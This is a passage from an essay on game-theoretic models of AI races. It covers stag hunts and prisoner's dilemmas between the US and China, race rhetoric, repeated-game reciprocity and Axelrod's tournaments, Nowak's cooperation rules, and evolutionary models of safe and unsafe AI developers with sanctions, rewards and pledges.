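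This reading needs no population, copying or weak selection, so it suits two superpowers much better. It also shows how much assurance a treaty has to provide. With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose for their trust dilemma, the threshold is only 11%, so even deeply suspicious governments would pause. In the worked game with q just above 10%, however, a state needs to be almost certain that its rival will pause before pausing makes sense.

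Each side also has to believe that the other is confident enough to pause. Suppose the threshold is 44% for both sides. The United States might be sure that China would like a joint pause and still expect China to race, because it thinks China sees only a 30% chance of an American pause. The United States should then race as well. This can happen even if neither government is hostile and both are right about what the other wants.

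### How a prediction can cause a race

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the idea to AI and retells the usual example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The related Thomas theorem holds that people respond to their interpretation of a situation, so even a mistaken interpretation can have real consequences.

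A stag hunt shows when this would happen in an AI race. Suppose q is 20%, W is 10 and D is 90, which puts the threshold at 44%. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause expects −10.4 from pausing and −13.2 from racing, so it pauses. Its advisers, newspapers and technology companies then spend a year telling it that a race is inevitable, and its estimate falls to 40%. It now expects −15.6 from pausing and −14.8 from racing, so it races. Its rival sees this and races too. Each side gets −18 instead of 0, and the prediction that a race was inevitable appears to have been correct.

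An announcement has this effect only if it moves somebody's belief across the threshold, which is easier when the threshold is high. At a 15% risk, a fall in confidence from 65% to 60% is enough to start a race, but at a 30% risk, confidence must drop below 26%. With D = 9W and a risk below 10%, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma and beliefs about the rival make no difference. Both governments would race even if each were persuaded that the other was peaceful, so it would be a mistake to blame the rhetoric for the race.

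Rhetoric can also make the prize, W, seem larger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If believing this raises a leader's W from 10 to 20 while D stays at 90, the risk needed for a stag hunt rises from 10% to about 18%. At a 15% risk, the leader then faces a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt, and assurances about the rival become useless.

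### The rhetoric of the US–China race

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, raised this worry well before the present boom in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the risks of race talk separately from those of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and about a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their argument and adds that a race, whether real or only a story, makes precautions and dialogue less likely.

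Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. Many who promote it stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. He writes that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

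Some of the evidence appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by one of his co-authors, so it is not an independent check. China's AI+ Initiative, its main AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. According to the article, Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch for government funding.

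Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do.

Published plans are weak evidence of Chinese intentions, because a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to describe it in a five-year plan. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have also said that they want to build AGI. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that Beijing is not racing, and this could change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted.

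There is a little direct evidence of that mechanism. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the US government released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told the meeting the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but we would expect it if the threshold for restraint depends on what each side believes about the other.

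The effect on American rules is easier to document. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that states should regulate as little as possible to outrun their adversaries. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who argued when announcing a hearing on the AI race that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not burden developers with European-style regulation. A country that gives up its safety rules for this reason also gives its rival more reason to expect it to race.

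If China is not racing, correcting the false belief that it is could be enough to keep the United States above its threshold. Better information would not change what the American companies do, because each correctly expects the others to race. Each would pause only if its rivals changed their behavior.

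## How repetition, reputation and population structure sustain cooperation

In the games so far, players could not respond to what a particular rival had done before. In a prisoner's dilemma, this leads to mutual defection from every starting point. Two players who expect to meet again can each cooperate on condition that the other does, so a player who defects now loses the other's cooperation later. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. The political scientist Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of future meetings the "shadow of the future" and argues that it can support cooperation even among egoists.

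### Retaliation and the chance of another round

Let w be the chance, after each round, that the two players will play another. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten if w is 90%. The harshest response to a defection is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

Two players who both do this cooperate throughout, and each expects R/(1 − w). A player who defects at once gets T in the first round and P in every later one, which comes to T + wP/(1 − w). Defecting therefore doesn't pay if:

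w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the threshold is 0.5. At w = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round.

A more lenient strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A permanent defector earns the same against it as against the grim trigger. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, compare tit-for-tat only with permanent defection, so they arrive at the same condition. But a player can also defect against tit-for-tat once and then make amends by cooperating while tit-for-tat retaliates. This gains T − R now and costs R − S one round later, so it is unprofitable only if:

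w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

Tit-for-tat has to meet both conditions to deter every kind of defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, the second is stricter and requires w to be at least 2/3. If w is 0.6, the grim trigger deters defection, but a player facing tit-for-tat can earn 7.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation, compared with 7.5 by always cooperating.

The threat also has to be credible. If w is 90% and one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other can retaliate or overlook it. Retaliating leads the two to take turns defecting, which gives the retaliator an expected payoff of about 26, compared with 30 for overlooking the mistake. Retaliation is the worse choice whenever w is above 2/3, the same range in which tit-for-tat deters defection. The grim trigger doesn't have this problem, since a player who expects permanent defection can do no better than defect too, but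 under it a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however large w is, because a lone cooperator among defectors loses P − S in the first round and never recovers it. As Taylor and Nowak point out, repetition therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma between tit-for-tat and permanent defection into a coordination game, like a stag hunt. A small group of tit-for-tat players can take over a population of defectors if its members expect to meet often enough. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit-for-tat spreads once its share of the population exceeds 50% when w is 60%, 20% when w is 75%, and about 6% when w is 90%.

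### What the folk theorem promises

The folk theorem generalises this result. If the players are patient enough and the game is likely enough to continue, there is an equilibrium for almost any level of cooperation that gives each player more than mutual defection would, whether they cooperate always, half the time or hardly ever. So defection is not necessarily the only equilibrium of the repeated game, even when the payoffs of a single round form a prisoner's dilemma.

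The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach, and permanent defection is still one of the possibilities. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who made small random changes to their strategies and kept any change that raised their own payoff. Cooperating gave the partner a benefit twice as large as the cost to the cooperator. From 100,000 random starting points, about 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation and most ended in mutual defection. Pairs that began with permanent defection never left it.

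Most pairs ended up cooperating when only one of the two players was selfish. The other player tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two were doing about equally well, and to narrow the gap when they were not. This player cooperated only occasionally and under certain conditions, which made cooperation the selfish player's best reply. This did not always work in a stag hunt, where one player alone may be unable to raise the joint payoff.

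The folk theorem also needs an uncertain end. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has any reason to cooperate in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Round 99 then has no influence on round 100, so both defect there too, and the argument runs back to the first round. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, note that this backward induction assumes players who are certain of each other's rationality. If a rival cooperates in the first round anyway, the assumption has failed, and the theory gives little guidance on what to do next. (People in experiments often cooperate until near the end.)

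### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The first tournament had fourteen entries. Each played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, the matches lasted 200 rounds and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. Tit-for-tat, which the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted, earned the highest average score.

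Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, which drew 63 strategies. The entrants knew the result of the first, but this time they did not know how long the matches would be. Axelrod drew the lengths from a distribution in which each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so w was more than 99%, far above the threshold of 2/3.

Axelrod argued that tit for tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, returns to cooperation when the other player does, and is simple enough for others to understand. It never outscores its opponent within a match, because it only returns defections the opponent has already made. It won the tournaments by doing fairly well against nearly every opponent, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other.

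A tournament with one set of entrants gives only one sample of the possible results, and for decades nobody could properly check this one because the code that ran it had been lost. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, with an average score of 2.88 points a round. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate version of tit-for-tat, which could break out of cycles of retaliation, scored 2.86 and won 31%, so it might have become the famous strategy with different luck.

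The program that originally came second fell to twelfth. Knight and colleagues corrected a bug in its code, but could not tell whether the bug had affected Axelrod's own results. When they added newer strategies, they found that the original mix of entrants had especially favoured tit-for-tat. Several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and when moves sometimes went wrong. The best-supported finding is that successful programs tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. There is much weaker evidence that tit-for-tat is the best strategy.

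### Why cooperation rises and falls

Mistakes are a serious problem for tit-for-tat. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a very long game, even a tiny error rate lowers their average to 2.25, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin.

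Nowak's *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (2006) describes two strategies that cope better. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. If cooperating costs one player c and gives the other a benefit b, the recommended chance of forgiveness is 1 − c/b, or two thirds when b is three times c. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the payoff was good (T or R) and changes it if the payoff was poor (P or S). When one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, get P, and then return to cooperation.

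Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to permanent defectors. It cooperates with them every second round, so a defector averages (T + P)/2. With Axelrod's payoffs this is 3, the same as mutual cooperation yields, so even in a game that never ends, a defector does as well against the strategy as the strategy does against itself. In the simpler game where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the strategy resists defectors only if b is more than twice c.

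Cooperation can also decay when nobody makes mistakes. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, everyone always cooperates, so players who cooperate unconditionally earn as much as everyone else. Their share can grow by chance, and defectors can exploit them without retaliation. At w = 90%, a lone defector earns 14 against a tit-for-tat player and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, while the rest of the population earns 30 per meeting. Once unconditional cooperators exceed about 44% of the population, defection spreads.

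In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy (one that never chooses at random) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players make no errors and another round is likely enough. When everyone follows the same pure strategy, some situations never arise. A newcomer that would behave differently only in those situations earns the same as the residents, so selection cannot remove it, and its presence may allow other strategies to invade. Errors change this because they eventually produce every situation, including those in which the newcomer behaves differently.

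The theorem applies to permanent defection too. A player who defects first but would respond to cooperation behaves exactly like a permanent defector as long as everyone defects. Lindgren and Verendel call such players Followers and included them in a game with a known last round. They added Convincers, who cooperate in the first two rounds whatever happens. In every equilibrium of this game, players defect from the start. Yet for a large range of payoffs, the simulated population didn't settle at an equilibrium, even when new strategies arose very rarely. Followers became common by drift, Convincers then did well with them, and cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles.

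Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a very large population with three strategies: permanent defection, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. Tit-for-tat players paid a small cost for keeping track of their partners. When strategies spread only through success, unconditional cooperators displace tit-for-tat, defectors then displace the cooperators, and defection persists. The researchers then added mutation, in which players occasionally switch strategy at random. Under some combinations of cost and mutation rate, the population cycled indefinitely from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back. A single type of mutation, from any one strategy to any other, was enough to produce such cycles. The outcome could still depend on the starting mix of strategies. When tit-for-tat players mutated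 into unconditional cooperators, for instance, some populations entered the cycle while others ended in permanent defection.

In finite populations, chance keeps such cycles going even where the equations for an infinite population predict a steady mixture. Bladon and colleagues worked out how random events amplify small fluctuations into regular swings between cooperation and defection. Both papers build on a model by Imhof and colleagues (2005), in which a finite population spent nearly all its time close to tit-for-tat.

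Other models favor defection, partly because of their mutation rates. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated players with many possible strategies, each based on the partner's last move. When mutation was very rare, cooperation was also rare unless its benefit was large compared with its cost. In a population of 100, a mutation rate of 1% to 3% produced high levels of cooperation even when the benefit was only slightly greater than the cost. At much higher rates, cooperation fell again because too many players were choosing at random.

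Tkadlec and colleagues explain the middle range by two effects. Regular mutation keeps adding reciprocators to a population of defectors, which makes it more likely that enough will be present at once to pass the tipping point. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, so unconditional cooperators do worse than reciprocators and can no longer spread by drift. Experiments suggest that people try new strategies fairly often, so models in which defection dominates because mutation is extremely rare may be too pessimistic.

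### Extortion

A player may also try to exploit a partner through repetition. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. A player can use an extortionate version to ensure, for example, that their gain above P is three times the other's.

With Axelrod's payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and its partner defected, 7/26 after it defected and its partner cooperated, and never after mutual defection. A partner who always cooperates averages 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner averages 3.73. The partner would average only 1 by always defecting, so a partner who cares only about its own score always cooperates.

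Extortion does badly once it becomes common. When two extortioners meet, each one's gain above P has to be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero and each player earns 1. A lone unconditional cooperator in a population of extortioners earns 1.91 from each of them, more than they earn from one another, so cooperators can invade. Extortion can therefore win every match and still lose to other strategies in an evolving population. This offers less reassurance in a contest between two superpowers, since neither has a population of other extortioners to meet. But a government that recognises what its rival is doing can refuse to give in and hold out for better terms.

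### Relatives, reputation, networks and groups

Nowak gives a simple rule for when each of five mechanisms, including direct reciprocity, can sustain cooperation. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator bears a cost c to give another player a benefit b, and a defector does neither. The table shows the five rules, with c set to 1 in the examples.

| Mechanism | Condition | Example |
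|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity: chance w of another round | w > c/b | At w = 50%, b must exceed 2 |
| Kin selection: relatedness r | r > c/b | For cousins (r = 1/8), b must exceed 8 |
| Indirect reciprocity: chance a of knowing a player's reputation | a > c/b | At a = 25%, b must exceed 4 |
| Network reciprocity: k neighbours each | b/c > k | With 4 neighbours, b must exceed 4 |
| Group selection: m groups of at most n members | b/c > 1 + n/m | With 20 groups of 10, b must exceed 1.5 |

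Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, gives the condition for cooperation between relatives. A gene that makes its carriers help relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. Full siblings share a gene by descent with probability 1/2 and cousins with probability 1/8. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the expected copies of the gene saved equal the one lost if he drowned.

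Under indirect reciprocity, a player who helps others gains a good reputation, and third parties return the help, so the same two players need not meet twice. Cooperators in Nowak's model help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Indirect reciprocity requires people to keep track of how others treat each other and to share what they learn. Nowak thinks that language and human intelligence evolved partly for that purpose.

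Network reciprocity works through clusters of cooperators. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) gives the example of four cooperators forming a square on a grid full of defectors. Each cooperator gains b from each of its two cooperating neighbours and loses c for each of the four neighbours it helps, so it earns 2b − 4c. A defector next to the square has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. The cooperators therefore earn more if b is greater than 4c. With b = 5 and c = 1, they earn 6 and the neighbouring defectors earn 5, so defectors who imitate their most successful neighbours start to cooperate.

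In the model of group selection, defectors multiply faster than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster than groups of defectors. Whenever a group splits, another dies out. Cooperation does best if there are many small groups, because competition between groups then has a stronger effect than competition within them.

### Objections to the five rules

These rules are simple partly because Nowak's game uses simplified payoffs, in which defecting gains a player c whether the partner cooperates or defects. Taylor and Nowak drop this restriction and get more complicated results. With Axelrod's payoffs, for example, relatedness below 1/4 leads to defection and relatedness above 2/3 leads to cooperation. Between those values, where siblings would fall, the two behaviours coexist. Under the same payoffs, the network model favours defection for any number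 of neighbours above two.

Researchers also dispute whether there are really five distinct mechanisms. Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, examined how each rule transforms the payoffs and initially concluded that all five worked differently. In 2020 they corrected a mistake in their treatment of reputation and counted four mechanisms, because direct and indirect reciprocity change the payoffs in exactly the same way. Multiplying the payoffs for direct reciprocity by 1 − w gives the payoffs for reputation, with w in place of a. Both mechanisms can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but neither can make cooperation the better choice among defectors. Relatedness, networks and groups can do that in some cases, so cooperation may then spread without first reaching a threshold share of the population.

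The two kinds of reciprocity have identical payoffs but differ in practice. Direct reciprocity requires the same pair to keep meeting, while reputation requires information about strangers. In simulations reported in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Righi and Takács (2018) found that direct reciprocity displaced reputation-based strategies unless the players had limited or faulty memories.

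Players also need a way to judge what others did, because refusing to help a known defector could be selfish or justified. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that simulated populations evolved a simple norm, under which helping a good player or refusing to help a bad one earns a good reputation, and doing the opposite earns a bad one. Nowak's rule includes the chance of knowing a person's reputation but leaves out how people form it. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (Redhead, Gervais and colleagues, 2024) found that people in four Colombian communities tended to give money to neighbours known for generosity and to punish those known for selfishness.

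In a longer-running dispute, some biologists regard kin selection and group selection as the same process in different notation, since members of a group are often related. Taylor and Nowak disagree, because relatives who recognise each other can cooperate in a population without groups, and competition between groups can favour cooperation through cultural imitation among unrelated people. They suggest assortment as a possible principle common to all five mechanisms, meaning that cooperators receive more of their help from other cooperators than they would by chance. However, they regard assortment as a result of the mechanisms, so it does not explain how cooperators find each other.

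The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Laurent Keller classify the mechanisms differently, including enforcement and cooperation that directly benefits the helper as well as reciprocity and kinship. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a study of reindeer that suckle each other's calves, summarises their classification. Taylor and Nowak do not count punishment as a separate mechanism, because punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, and models usually explain the willingness to do it by reciprocity or reputation. But a treaty or a law works mainly by enforcement and by changing what each party gains, so five rules for unregulated populations are an incomplete guide to what governments could do.

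The network rule assumes that players imitate successful neighbours and that payoffs influence them only weakly. As Dercole and colleagues explain, network reciprocity disappears if players instead choose whatever gives the highest payoff in the next round, because defection is then the best reply in every position on every network. In their model, players look at least two rounds ahead and temporarily stop dealing with neighbours who have defected. Cooperation then takes over again if its benefit is large enough relative to the number of neighbours. A network can therefore also help players who calculate, but they need direct reciprocity too.

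### Races with one decisive winner

Reciprocity sustains cooperation only if players meet again, recognise who defected and can retaliate so that the defector loses more than it gained. Reputation can replace repeated meetings if third parties learn what happened and respond to it. Networks and groups sustain cooperation only if cooperators keep most of its benefits among themselves. This is hard to achieve in a race for a single prize, because a developer that holds back helps all its rivals, wherever they are in the population.

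A more fundamental objection is that a race with a decisive winner is not a repeated game. In the two-player AI game with W = 10, D = 90 and a 5% risk of losing control, T is 5, R is 0 and P is −4.5. If the two sides could play that game repeatedly, the grim trigger would sustain mutual restraint whenever the chance of another round, w, was above 53%. But the first superintelligence can prevent any later one, so a side that builds while its rival pauses gets 5 and never faces retaliation. Since restraint is worth 0 in every round, no value of w can make it worth more than building.

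Restraint could still be in each side's interest for another reason. Suppose that each round of joint restraint brings both sides a benefit of 1, perhaps from safer and less powerful AI, and that building superintelligence ends these benefits. Restraint is then worth 1/(1 − w), where w is the chance of another peaceful round, and this exceeds 5 if w is above 80%. Each side is deterred by the loss of these future benefits, since its rival cannot punish it. This incentive is weak if the sides expect the decisive step to be only a round or two away. If they know exactly when it will come, backward induction removes whatever incentive reciprocity might have added.

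The objection is strongest if the outcome of the race depends on one sudden step. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends dividing a one-shot dilemma into small portions with an uncertain end wherever possible. A race with many visible steps may already resemble this.

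## Evolutionary models of safe and unsafe AI developers

A race with many steps gives developers time to respond to each other, but a large prize at the end may outweigh any retaliation along the way. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built an evolutionary model of such a race, and several later papers extend the model.

### A race of many rounds

Two developers race for supremacy in a field of AI, and reaching it takes L steps. In each round, each developer chooses to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer takes precautions, which reduce its payoff by c, and advances one step. An unsafe developer skips them and advances s steps (s > 1), so a developer that is always unsafe finishes in L/s rounds.

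In every round, the developers share a benefit, b, from the AI market in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and developers who finish together split it. A developer may also suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The chance is p if it is unsafe in every round, p/2 if it is unsafe in half of them, and zero if it is always safe. A disaster does not harm the developer's rival.

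The table shows what a developer earns per round, before accounting for the prize or a possible disaster. It uses b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, as Han and colleagues do in most of their examples.

| This developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

These payoffs alone make the game a deadlock. Precautions cost money and do not enlarge the market, so each developer does better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, and only the risk of disaster gives them a reason to be safe.

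Each developer in the model follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. Conditionally safe developers play tit-for-tat, with safe development as cooperation. The 100 developers race in pairs, tend to copy whoever earns more per round, and very occasionally try another strategy at random.

### When the prize is near

The prize counts as near if, spread over the rounds of the race, it is worth much more than the market income. With B = 10,000 and L = 100, for example, it is worth 100 a round, compared with a market benefit of 4. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Because it finishes in fewer rounds, it earns sB/L a round from the prize, multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − p. If p is 60%, the average payoffs per round are:

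| Strategy | Against always safe | Against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |
| Conditionally safe | 51 | 2 |

When developers are either always safe or always unsafe, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe developers take over, and everyone earns 30.8 instead of the 51 they would earn if all were safe.

Reciprocity hardly matters here. A conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, because both move at the same speed from then on. Its retaliation reduces the rival's market income, but the rival still wins the prize, and its payoff falls only from 61.0 to 60.8.

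Two thresholds for p follow from the prize alone, since the market income and the cost of safety are small beside it. Two safe developers earn B/(2L) each per round, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p)sB/(2L). Safety is therefore better for both if 1 > s(1 − p), which means:

p > 1 − 1/s

Selection favours safety if safety is risk-dominant. A safe developer earns B/(2L) against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)sB/L against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. With even odds on the rival's choice, safety pays better if B/(2L) > (1 − p)(sB/L + sB/(2L)), or 1 > 3s(1 − p), which means:

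p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Both results match the formulas that Han and colleagues derive. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Adding market income and the cost of safety back raises the first to 34% and leaves the second unchanged. Unsafe development earns developers more and spreads below the first threshold, as safe development does above the second. The paper calls the range between them the dilemma zone, where selection favors the outcome that is worse for developers.

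The dilemma zone contains two games. Being safe is the best reply to a safe rival once the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67% in the example. The race is a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67% and a stag hunt above that. Even well above 78%, a population that starts out unsafe may stay unsafe for a long time. At a 90% risk, safety spreads by imitation only if at least about 18% of developers are already safe.

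| Speed of unsafe developers (s) | Safety is better for all | Safety is an equilibrium | Selection favours safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 89% |

Even with a speed advantage of only 10%, unsafe developers prevail until the risk of disaster reaches 70%, because the smallest lead wins the entire prize. Adding competitors raises this threshold. With five developers in each race and s = 1.5, selection favours safety only when the risk exceeds 94%, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. Safety is still better for everyone once the risk exceeds 33%.

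### When the prize is distant

If the race takes a million steps, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and market income decides the outcome. Two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk, so both do better by being safe when the risk is above 50%. Selection favours developers that are always safe over those that are always unsafe when the risk is above 64%. Conditionally safe developers do much better, because they fall behind only in the first round and then earn as much from the market as an unsafe rival. By the paper's formulas, selection favours them when the risk is above 25%.

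When the risk of disaster is between 25% and 50%, developers would be safer than is good for their own profits. From results like this, Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in a long race. This conclusion depends on a questionable assumption in their formulas, that a conditionally safe developer runs no risk of disaster, even though it acts unsafely from the second round on when its rival is unsafe. If it ran the same risk as its rival, selection would favour it only when that risk was above 50%, which is also where safety becomes better for both developers, so there would be no excess of safety to correct. Reciprocity could still sustain safety in a long race, but only when the risk of disaster was higher.

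In the model, an unsafe developer can also be exposed, and it then loses its income for that round. Exposure changes little when the prize is near, because the developer still wins the prize. In a long race, exposure can determine which strategy selection favours. If every unsafe round had a 50% chance of exposure, selection would favour developers that are always safe, even with no risk of disaster.

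### The value of speed and the cost of disaster

"Better for all" here means better for the developers. The model does not include the public, and its only measure of social welfare is the developers' average payoff.

The payoffs are also averages per round. Two unsafe developers who finish a 100-round race in 67 rounds therefore earn the prize at one and a half times the normal rate. Averaging makes sense if they can start another race straight away, or if getting the technology sooner is worth a lot. For a technology that can be won only once, the total payoff over the race seems a better measure. Two unsafe developers then share the same prize as two safe ones, but with an added risk of losing it. When the prize is near, safety is therefore better for both at practically any level of risk, and selection favours safety when the risk is above 67%, whatever the value of s. With a near prize,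 the zone in which everybody gains from unsafe development exists only because the model counts speed as a benefit in itself.

The model also sets a small penalty for disaster. A developer that suffers one ends up with nothing, which is hardly worse than losing the race. Suppose it also lost an amount equal to the prize. With payoffs per round and s = 1.5, safety would then be better for all when the risk of disaster is above 11%, instead of 33%, and selection would favour safety above 33%, instead of 78%. If the safe rival suffered the same loss, selection would favour safety only above 47%, because safety would no longer protect a developer from its rival's disaster.

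Han and colleagues tried a version with shared disasters and found that the thresholds for a near prize stayed the same. In that version, however, the safe rival can lose only what it has earned, which is almost nothing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the game in which only a winner can suffer a disaster, so a careless loser keeps its market income.

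### Sanctions and rewards

When the prize can be won soon, speed decides the race, so an obvious remedy is to change how fast developers move. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added safe developers who punish a rival that was unsafe in the previous round. The punishment, perhaps reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it, slows down both developers.

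If a punishment takes 1 off the rival's speed of 1.5 and 0.3 off the punisher's speed of 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins. Even a punishment that slows both sides equally can work. If it stops both, neither gets the prize, and selection favours punishers throughout the dilemma zone. By contrast, in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher.

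Punishment that harms its target a lot and the punisher only a little has a drawback, which the researchers call over-regulation. Punishers then win their races even when the risk is below 33%, so the population becomes safe although the developers would have earned more by taking risks. This is a reasonable worry for a slightly unreliable product that its maker can repair. It matters much less in a single race with a catastrophic risk, because the developers would have lost almost nothing over the whole race by being safe.

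Rewards promote safety less directly. A rewarding developer slows itself down to speed up a safe partner. Rewarders can displace unsafe developers, but developers who are always safe soon displace the rewarders, because they accept this help and give none. Rewards can therefore move a population from unsafe to safe development. If a reward adds 3 to the partner's speed and slows the giver by 1.5, selection favours rewarders over unsafe developers above a 44% risk, compared with 78% for developers who are safe but give no rewards.

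Rewards do not cause over-regulation, because unsafe developers still outcompete those that are always safe when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. However, rewards may not arise by themselves, since punishers displaced rewarders in a population that contained both.

### Voluntary pledges

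Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a remedy that does not require anyone to know the risk. Before the race, each of the two developers can offer to develop AI safely. The agreement takes effect only if both offer, and only a developer that breaks it faces punishment, either from its partner or from an outside institution. A developer that refuses is free to be unsafe, and one that offers but finds no partner is unsafe as well.

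At a 60% risk, two honest pledgers earn 51 each, minus the small cost of making the agreement. A pledger that meets a refuser earns 30.8, the same as the refuser, so offering a pledge puts a developer at almost no disadvantage. A developer that was safe without an agreement would earn 0.6 against a refuser. In the simulations, refusers prevailed when the risk was low, pledgers who punish cheats when it was intermediate, and developers who are safe without any pledge when it was high. By the model's measure, each was the best outcome for the developers at that level of risk.

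Pledges are vulnerable to developers that make them and then break them. Such a developer gets a payoff of 61 against a partner who doesn't punish. These developers persist if punishing them greatly lowers the punisher's own payoff or barely lowers theirs. Agreement also becomes harder with more parties, because any developer can block a pledge that binds only if everyone joins.

### Unequal developers

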